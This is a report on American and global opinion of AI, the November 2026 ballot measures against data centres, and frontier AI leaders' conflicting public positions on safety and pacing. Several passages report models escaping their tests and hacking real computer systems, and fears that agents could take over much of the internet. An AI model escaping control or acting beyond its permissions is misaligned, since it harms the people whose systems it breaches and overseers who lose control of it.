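A visible site helps opponents organise, as when British campaigners tore up GM crops in trial fields. Data centres give opponents of AI such a site, and councils can refuse to permit them. But a site isn't essential, since care.data lost public support without one. Powerful allies with their own reasons may be more useful. Coal interests helped slow nuclear power, and Kreisky's rivals helped keep Zwentendorf shut.

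Even successful opposition usually blocks a technology only within one country. Austria imports electricity from neighbours that run nuclear reactors, and about 440 reactors operate worldwide. Companies and governments that want AI data centres in a particular town should probably take these cases seriously. The same cases are much less encouraging for anyone who hopes public opposition will keep superintelligence from being built anywhere in the world.

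This evidence comes from a handful of cases that people remember because they were dramatic. A technology that investors quietly dropped because they expected protests leaves little trace, so the list may understate the public's power. Even careful studies can miss such cases. The 34-country study of reactors leaves out Austria because it covers only countries that have run a nuclear plant.

The bias also runs the other way, because people forget worries that came to nothing. In the survey that followed GM Nation?, 51% of respondents were concerned about GM food and 52% about radiation from mobile phone handsets, yet hardly anyone now cites the mobile phone as a technology that the public nearly stopped.

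## What the public thinks of AI, and where opposition has stopped projects

More Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, yet about half of Americans use it. The history of earlier technologies suggests that worry alone seldom stops a technology, and that it matters more whether worried people can refuse something its developers need. AI companies need land and electricity, and in November 2026 people in dozens of American towns could vote on whether the companies should get them.

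### Opinion in the United States since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned in June 2026 and 9% were more excited. In 2021 the figures were 37% and 18%.

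Nearly all of the rise between those two dates came between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. The share who were mainly concerned went from 38% to 52% that year and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Although the total has barely changed, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Figures for a single age group are less reliable than the total, but shifts of 12 or 13 points are probably more than chance.

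Many of these worries are about work. In the same survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% thought it would lead to more.

Any one polling organisation may ask an odd question, so Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five used probability samples, meaning that the pollsters picked people at random, for instance by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Many cheaper polls use panels that anyone can join, which can produce badly wrong results. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

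| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% gave the positive answer |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative views than positive |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
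| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but by very different margins. In Pew's survey, the worried outnumber the excited by nearly six to one, while in Quinnipiac's, pessimists outnumber optimists by well under two to one.

Much of that difference arises because Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, which 37% did. Quinnipiac's two figures cover all but about a tenth of its respondents, so most people with mixed feelings must have picked a side. If Pew's 37% had been forced to choose and had split evenly, its result would have been roughly 70% to 28%, much closer to Quinnipiac's. The questions also measure different things, since someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more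 good than harm.

Americans lean against AI, but it is misleading to say that only 9% of them see any good in it. Pew has also changed its wording slightly. Roser notes that the 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the comparison with that year is slightly inexact.

People's opinions of AI also depend on what it is used for. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in Pew's June survey, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet most were open to AI doing a range of medical and administrative jobs if a person reviewed its work. They were most willing to let it translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims.

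### Countries where people are more hopeful

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Across 25 countries surveyed in 2025, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*. In 15 of the countries, the most common answer was "equally concerned and excited". In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned.

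Pew repeated the survey with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. Australia had the highest share of mainly concerned people, at 53%, while excitement outweighed concern in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, according to the Russian news site АПН (*Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ*, 2026).

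A Gallup poll published within a week of Pew's found that adults expressed more positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries it covered, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In 25 of them, most of the people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. These results are easier to reconcile with Pew's than the headlines suggest, because Gallup asked about positive and negative feelings rather than concern and excitement, and put at least some of its questions only to people who were aware of AI. Gallup also found high levels of worry in Western countries, as *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports. A third poll, described by GZERO Media (2026), found that advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, with the United States and Canada the least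 optimistic of all.

National wealth doesn't fully explain this. People in rich countries have more office jobs to lose, and people in poorer ones may have more to gain from a cheap tutor or a doctor's advice by phone. But South Korea is rich, and more of its people are excited about AI than concerned, even though 76% expect it to destroy more jobs than it creates, the joint highest share in the 2026 survey.

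National averages can also make countries look more different than they are. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest was among people in the same country. A company looking for a welcoming country will therefore still find many worried people there. The Philippines, which is not a rich country, had the highest concern on all three questions.

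### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Distrust of AI companies in the United States is broad but has not grown lately. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). But since 2024 distrust has fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Perhaps Democrats are reacting to the companies' closeness to the Trump administration, although the survey question did not cover their reasons.

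Americans think even less of the alternative. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. People also trust AI companies less than technology companies in general. In the 2024 edition of a large annual survey on trust by the public relations firm Edelman, 76% of people worldwide said they trusted technology companies, while 53% trusted AI companies, down from 61% five years earlier. In the United States, trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35% over the same period. Edelman recruits people online, so its figures may not be exact, and they are now more than two years old.

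There is less good evidence about public trust in the people who run AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and America show that distrust extends to technology executives. In early 2025 Pew found that 67% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Mark Zuckerberg and 54% of Elon Musk. But Zuckerberg has run Facebook through two decades of scandals, and Musk was then cutting the federal government's workforce for Trump, so both figures are little evidence of attitudes to AI. Most people have never heard of the heads of frontier labs such as Dario Amodei, so polls about them measure very little.

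Executives' conduct may also affect how people see the industry. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, lists Jensen Huang's November 2026 resignation as head of Nvidia among several blows to trust in AI. This is a journalist's judgement, and polls have not yet shown whether the public noticed.

### Experts and the public

AI experts view AI much more favourably than the American public does. In surveys published in 2025, Pew compared about 1,000 AI experts with more than 5,000 American adults. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. Job losses from AI highly concerned 56% of the public, compared with 25% of the experts. About half of the experts would trust AI with important decisions, but only 13% of the public would.

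Nearly 80% of the experts also thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of Americans said they did. The experts may have been partly right, because AI runs inside products that people don't recognise as AI. Yam suggested that this hidden use makes people more uneasy than the early internet did. People knew when they were going online. In 1999, Pew found that 62% liked having access to so much information.

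*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts' greater knowledge may not fully explain the gap, so teaching the public about AI might not close it. The study surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do, such as creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when they judged whether a development would be good overall. A member of the public who accepted all of an expert's estimates might therefore still judge a development less favourably.

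AI researchers and the British public agree more about which harms AI could cause than about its overall value. *What are AI researchers worried about?* reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers worldwide, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared with British polls. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. When asked to choose from a list of harms, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

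O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers which *one* thing worried them most, and only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. They take this as evidence that public debate gives such threats too much prominence. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who thought the risk of extinction was serious but worried slightly more about misuse would not be counted in the 3%. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and most participants worked in universities rather than at frontier labs. They answered in the summer of 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then.

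Experts and the public are both imperfect judges. Experts understand the technology better, but many chose their career because they thought AI was promising, and most would lose something if the public turned against it. The public has less to gain from AI's success and knows more about its own jobs and schools. Experts' views surely deserve more weight on whether AI might escape human control. But it is hard to see why an AI researcher's preference should count for more than a bus driver's in deciding whether a given risk is worth taking for a given benefit.

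### Using AI while distrusting it

More than a billion people now use AI assistants. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people on Earth, and Alphabet said a month later that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

In Pew's February survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Most respondents (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought too slowly.

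About half of Americans don't use chatbots, which resolves some of this apparent contradiction. The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of non-users cite lack of interest, rather than lack of access or skill. If 49% of people use chatbots and 59% distrust AI companies, the overlap could be as small as 8% of the population, so the users and the distrusters could be mostly different people.

Younger adults use chatbots most and are also the most pessimistic about AI. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

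One reason is that people judge the effect on themselves separately from the effect on everyone. In the same survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it. People were also less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive) than about its effect on society. These views are consistent, since a student can find that a chatbot improves her essays and still worry that people will stop learning to write.

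The other reason is that most uses require little trust. Americans can rely on OpenAI to plan a holiday without relying on it to be careful with superintelligence. The most common uses are searching for information, at 42% of adults, and tasks at work, at 38% of those with jobs. A bad recipe from a chatbot, for example, does little harm. Far fewer people use one in ways that would leave them vulnerable to the company behind it, with 10% seeking emotional support and 4% companionship. Some use is also barely voluntary, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above the results.

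Heavy use of AI gives developers some protection, even though it may not amount to consent. Facebook kept growing after Cambridge Analytica because its critics kept using it, and AI companies may benefit from the same habit. Public opinion was still changing late in 2026, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) appeared amid developers' public warnings. But people who had become more worried could do little about it as customers.

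### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry lost 40 of them.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans approved in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit would allow a modest facility for ordinary business computing but not a large AI site, which can use hundreds of megawatts. All seven measures in Illinois went against the industry. Communities in California and Florida also voted for bans.

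The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres. Even there, voters were not deciding whether to invite a data centre in. Applied Digital had been building a large one near the town since 2025, so some voters may have thought they had more to lose than gain from new rules.

The towns behind the 40 to 1 score were not a random sample, so it does not measure national opinion. Local questions tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry enough to collect signatures or press their council for a vote, and places that are content with their data centres rarely hold a referendum. But opposition extended beyond these towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll taken the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

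The total also combines measures with very different legal effects. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts them into several kinds.

A local ban or megawatt cap on data centres applies only inside the town that passes it, so a developer can look for land just across the boundary, where the building would draw on the same grid. Such laws usually don't affect existing data centres, and a state legislature can often override them.

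A zoning referendum is narrower, because it asks voters whether to keep or undo a council's decision to allow a data centre on particular land. A company that loses can return with another site or a different plan. A vote on an agreement with a developer is narrower still, because it decides whether to keep a deal between the town and the company, such as one on taxes or water, and may not decide whether the company can build.

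Other measures don't immediately stop any project. Voters in a Wisconsin community decided that any development costing more than $450 million would need their approval, which gives them a veto over future projects. Advisory questions, like those in New Jersey and parts of Illinois, have no legal force. A council can ignore the result, though its members will face the same voters at the next election.

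Politicians had begun to change course before November. In January 2026 Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, called for an end to her state's tax exemption for data centres. A month later J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, who had signed tax breaks for data centres into law in 2019, proposed to stop granting new ones for two years. Neither governor proposed to keep data centres out, and stopping a subsidy is an easy concession for a politician because it also helps to balance the budget.

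In the election, Sherrod Brown made data centres a central theme of his campaign for the Senate in Ohio and beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Pandey adds that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, was another incumbent linked to data centres who lost. These results are weak evidence that data centres decided either race, because Democrats did well across the country that night, but other candidates may still copy Brown's approach.

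### Bills, water, noise and AI itself

Most of the reported reasons for voting against data centres would apply equally to other large industrial sites, such as aluminium smelters. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, and describes the votes as part of a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

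Some of these complaints are older than the present AI boom. Chandler, Arizona, had received complaints about data centre noise for years when it restricted new data centres in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT came out.

AI itself probably now plays some part in opposition to data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, along with electricity costs and local control. Someone who fears losing her job to AI cannot vote against language models, so opposing a data centre may be the closest she can get. People may also put up with noise from a building they think is useful, such as a hospital, but resent the same noise from one they think will put them out of work.

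One could test this by asking residents whether they would accept a building that used as much water and power but did something else. The November ballots did not include that question, but the companies' promises earlier in the year about electricity bills and water provide a rough substitute, since voters turned against data centres anyway. Bills and water may never have been the main problem, but it is equally possible that people had not heard of the promises or did not believe them.

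If residents mainly object to a data centre's local effects, such as noise and higher electricity bills, developers could win many of them back with quieter cooling, better sites and binding agreements on electricity. Those changes would not address an objection to AI itself. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence should also be careful about claiming opponents of data centres as allies, because a family that wants a lower electricity bill may be happy for the data centre to be built elsewhere.

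### What opposition has cost the industry

Data Center Watch, a project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, produced the best-known estimates of the value of data-centre projects blocked or delayed by local opposition. It reported that opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months.

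These large sums are the announced value of whole projects, not losses, and companies have good reason to announce big numbers. A delayed project may open a year late, and a developer refused by one authority may turn to another, as the one in Tucson did when it pursued its project outside the city limits. For comparison, OpenAI and its partners valued Stargate, a single American building programme announced in January 2025, at $500 billion. The counts also predate the November votes, which may discourage companies from proposing some projects at all, and a tally of blocked projects would not include projects that were never proposed.

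Opposition has also reduced political support for the industry. Pandey reports that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January 2027, and to call AI executives to testify. Investors became nervous in the same weeks, but local voters' opposition was only part of the reason, because investors also worried that the industry's enormous spending might never pay off.

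Opponents have not interrupted the development or use of AI. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 working data centres, and the November measures mainly concerned future construction. A company can train a model in one state and serve it to customers in another, so a town that bans data centres does not reduce the AI available to its residents. None of the reported measures restricted which models a company may train or release.

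Enough local refusals could eventually slow AI down by making sites more expensive and slower to obtain. Frontier labs need more computing power for each generation of models, and they would get less of it for their money. To slow the technology as a whole, however, refusals would have to spread faster than companies could find willing places, including abroad. The countries where people are most hopeful about AI might welcome the business.

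## What AI developers say in public, and where they contradict one another

To judge whether AI might escape human control, most people have to rely on what developers say, and developers contradict one another. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of one frontier lab called on the whole industry to slow down, while Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, dismissed such worries as "made up".

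AI companies contradict one another, and so do people who work for the same company. A company's conduct may also contradict its public statements, and some executives have said nearly the opposite of what they said a year or two earlier. It is wrong for a company to call for strict rules in public and work against them in private, but not for someone to change their mind because of new evidence.

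### The record up to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a single sentence urging the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", as it does with nuclear war and pandemics. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it.

Geoffrey Hinton signed too, having just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, and told the BBC the next month that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for work on the methods behind modern AI. At the end of 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

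Altman changed his position on regulation. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that he favoured an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

### July to September 2026

Developers' warnings grew more frequent in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that models had escaped from their tests and hacked into real computer systems.

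On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said no company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools were for slowing down if it ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which may be why so many senior people felt able to sign it. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

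On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He said the people building AI earnestly believed that "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

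Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied that he agreed AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of it happening within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Researchers had given similar estimates before. Fortune (2026) compares his figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Unlike the anonymous academics who answered that survey, Hubinger gave his estimate under his own name while working at a frontier lab to prevent that outcome.

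The following weekend Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

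The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law would otherwise forbid it.
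3. Democratic governments seek a similar agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability, but he said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. His other reason for pacing was that society must have a say in how AI is used and needs time to discuss it.

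### Between companies

Nearly all the other heads of large AI companies had responded by 16 September, when Huamani (2026) collected their views for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Executive | Slowing down together | Who should check that AI is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, OpenAI | For: progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" | Independent assessors, under national rules |
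| Elon Musk, xAI | For: "Dario is right" | Rival companies, given a week or two with each new model |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For: "the direction is correct" | A standards body, probably funded by the industry |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few labs | Evaluators inside the labs, with many countries and fields represented |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company |
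| Huang, Nvidia | Against | Each company, under pressure from the market |

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Even Huang and Zuckerberg, who rely on markets and courts, expect companies to delay unsafe products, and Altman said AI progress would still be rapid. Everyone in the table accepts that a company should sometimes hold back its own technology, but they disagree about whether to trust a company to decide this alone.

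That depends on whether competition makes labs more careful or less. Zuckerberg and Huang trust it to make them more careful. The letter's signatories think it pressures every lab not to slow down. Amodei thinks it can do either. He fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, but he founded Anthropic partly hoping to start a "race to the top", in which labs copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers.

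Developers disagree partly about who would be in charge. Musk doubted that government officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was safe to release, and preferred to let competitors check one another. Nadella objected to control by "a handful of entities", a group that might well exclude Microsoft. Few of these proposals give citizens any role, though Nadella wanted academics involved.

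Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the aim of building advanced AI safely, but thought that developers made it harder by treating models as if they were people. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity was "already an immense challenge".

On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that other executives were attacking a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as accusing unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans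 such as "human control" without changing anything in their products.

*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman, who might have been expected to disagree with Amodei about the slogans, agreed with him. Amodei also said that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea", but that he had mixed views on letting it design a cancer drug or write software by itself. Few of his rivals would probably disagree, since most of them sell AI that writes software.

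### Inside one company

The clearest split is at Meta. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, but Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, had signed the July letter. "AI is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for," Zhao commented beneath it. A vice-president for AI research at Meta and its director of alignment and risk also signed. All the commenters spoke for themselves rather than their employers, and one can consistently want a way to slow AI development and think that nobody should use it yet. Still, Zhao called the coming risks "unprecedented", which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's confidence that each lab will manage on its own.

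Anthropic's leaders also sound different from one another. In a television interview that September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Writing as So8res (2026), he says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost at once. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

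Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment science at Amodei's company, had just put the chance of everyone dying at more than 10%. The two statements may be compatible, because 10% is not high for most purposes, and Amodei may have meant the risk if labs took proper care. In November he wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". But an ordinary viewer would hardly guess Hubinger's estimate from the interview.

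Some staff also voiced their worries anonymously. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and people's control of it was widening dangerously fast. Readers can't assess anonymous sources or tell how many of their colleagues disagreed. Staff who think a model is dangerous would contradict their company if it released the model anyway, but not if it withheld the model because of their worries.

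The claim that many people at Anthropic want to hand decisions to AI is even harder to assess. It also rests on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson's reply doesn't show what the staff believe. The spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

### Words and actions

Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes the most common complaint about the frontier labs, which is that their leaders call AI potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. Musk is an extreme case. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, about two weeks after incorporating xAI to compete with the other labs.

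Labs usually defend themselves by saying that none of them can safely stop alone. Suppose two labs would each prefer that both slow down, but each expects to be overtaken if it slows down by itself. Both will keep racing, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A lab in that position can ask for a rule that binds everyone without being hypocritical.

Amodei also argues that a lab that refused to build powerful AI would leave the field to less careful companies and authoritarian governments, while a careful lab in the lead can pull the others towards better practices. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the labs closely, thinks the benefits do not justify this acceleration. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published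 on 2 December, he objected that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best safety practice on offer is "woefully inadequate". Soares is unsure whether it can be right to build a deadly technology because others would build it worse, but he thinks anyone who makes this excuse has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation that makes it necessary.

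That seems a fair test, and a better one than asking why the labs don't just stop. A lab trapped in a race should do whatever it can to end the race and accept sacrifices that don't depend on its rivals.

Anthropic has a mixed record of putting its mission ahead of commercial advantage. It has begun working with evaluators inside the company, though it probably gives up little by doing so. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but says that at other times it doesn't.

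In October, a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than a bill already under discussion and weaker in others, and argued that it would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". The next month, Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The leaked draft was not a final position, and Anthropic may have changed its mind after hearing the criticism. But people who knew only the essay would have had the wrong idea of what the company had recently been drafting.

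Anthropic also stood to gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. If every lab slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei himself promised in his essay that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf was willing to assume the concern was sincere, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Self-interest can't fully explain the support Amodei received, though, since Altman and Musk were both behind and still backed him within days (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

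### Changes of mind

Altman supported licensing in 2023, warned against government approval in 2025, and moved back towards regulation in 2026. Just before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would support ways of deciding when development "should slow or stop". A government can require safety tests without approving each model, so these positions aren't exact opposites. But in 2025 Altman was worried about America's lead, and in 2026 he said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

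Amodei changed his position just as much, over eight months. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks that also warned against "doomerism". It called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones slowed down. In June Amodei wrote that government action was at least a year behind AI's progress, and Anthropic published a proposed law on testing frontier models. In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace".

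He gave two reasons for the change, both events of that summer, so he could not have cited them in January. They are reasons to think that slowing down had become more urgent, but his objection in January was that it was impossible, and China had not become any more likely to stop. Amodei later responded to that objection, though he could have given much the same answer in January. As Mowshowitz summarises it, America has other means of holding China back, such as restrictions on chips, and enough of a lead to allow some caution.

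Amodei's November essay still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after his company asked for a way to pause. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. It is consistent to want the ability to pause and hope not to use it. But "pause", "pace" and "slow" sound much alike to people outside the industry, and Amodei has supported one and opposed another in the same year.

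His estimates of the danger are also hard to reconcile. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later he told Cooper that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high, but in the same month he published an essay saying he had become more worried. He may have had different outcomes in mind, since a bad outcome need not mean extinction. He may also have been choosing his words for a television audience.

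Huang and LeCun have been more consistent. Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". AI can do much more now than it could in 2023, and a person whose view has not changed at all since then should be able to explain why.

### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics think developers talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, made this case in October 2026 in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writing, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails" (Serazio, 2026). AI companies spend enormous sums and need investors to believe the technology will be worth it, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at the time. Without accusing anyone of lying, Serazio says a warning can be "*both*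 alarmist and advertising", and that it helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to.

In 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run large AI labs, of wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

Coxon's case is hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their promised shares, and he left after four. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he held shares. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and politicians were citing him as a reason to restrict it, neither of which was likely to raise its value. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which he would probably have left out if he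 had wanted only to cause a sensation. He was worried about what competition would make the company do later.

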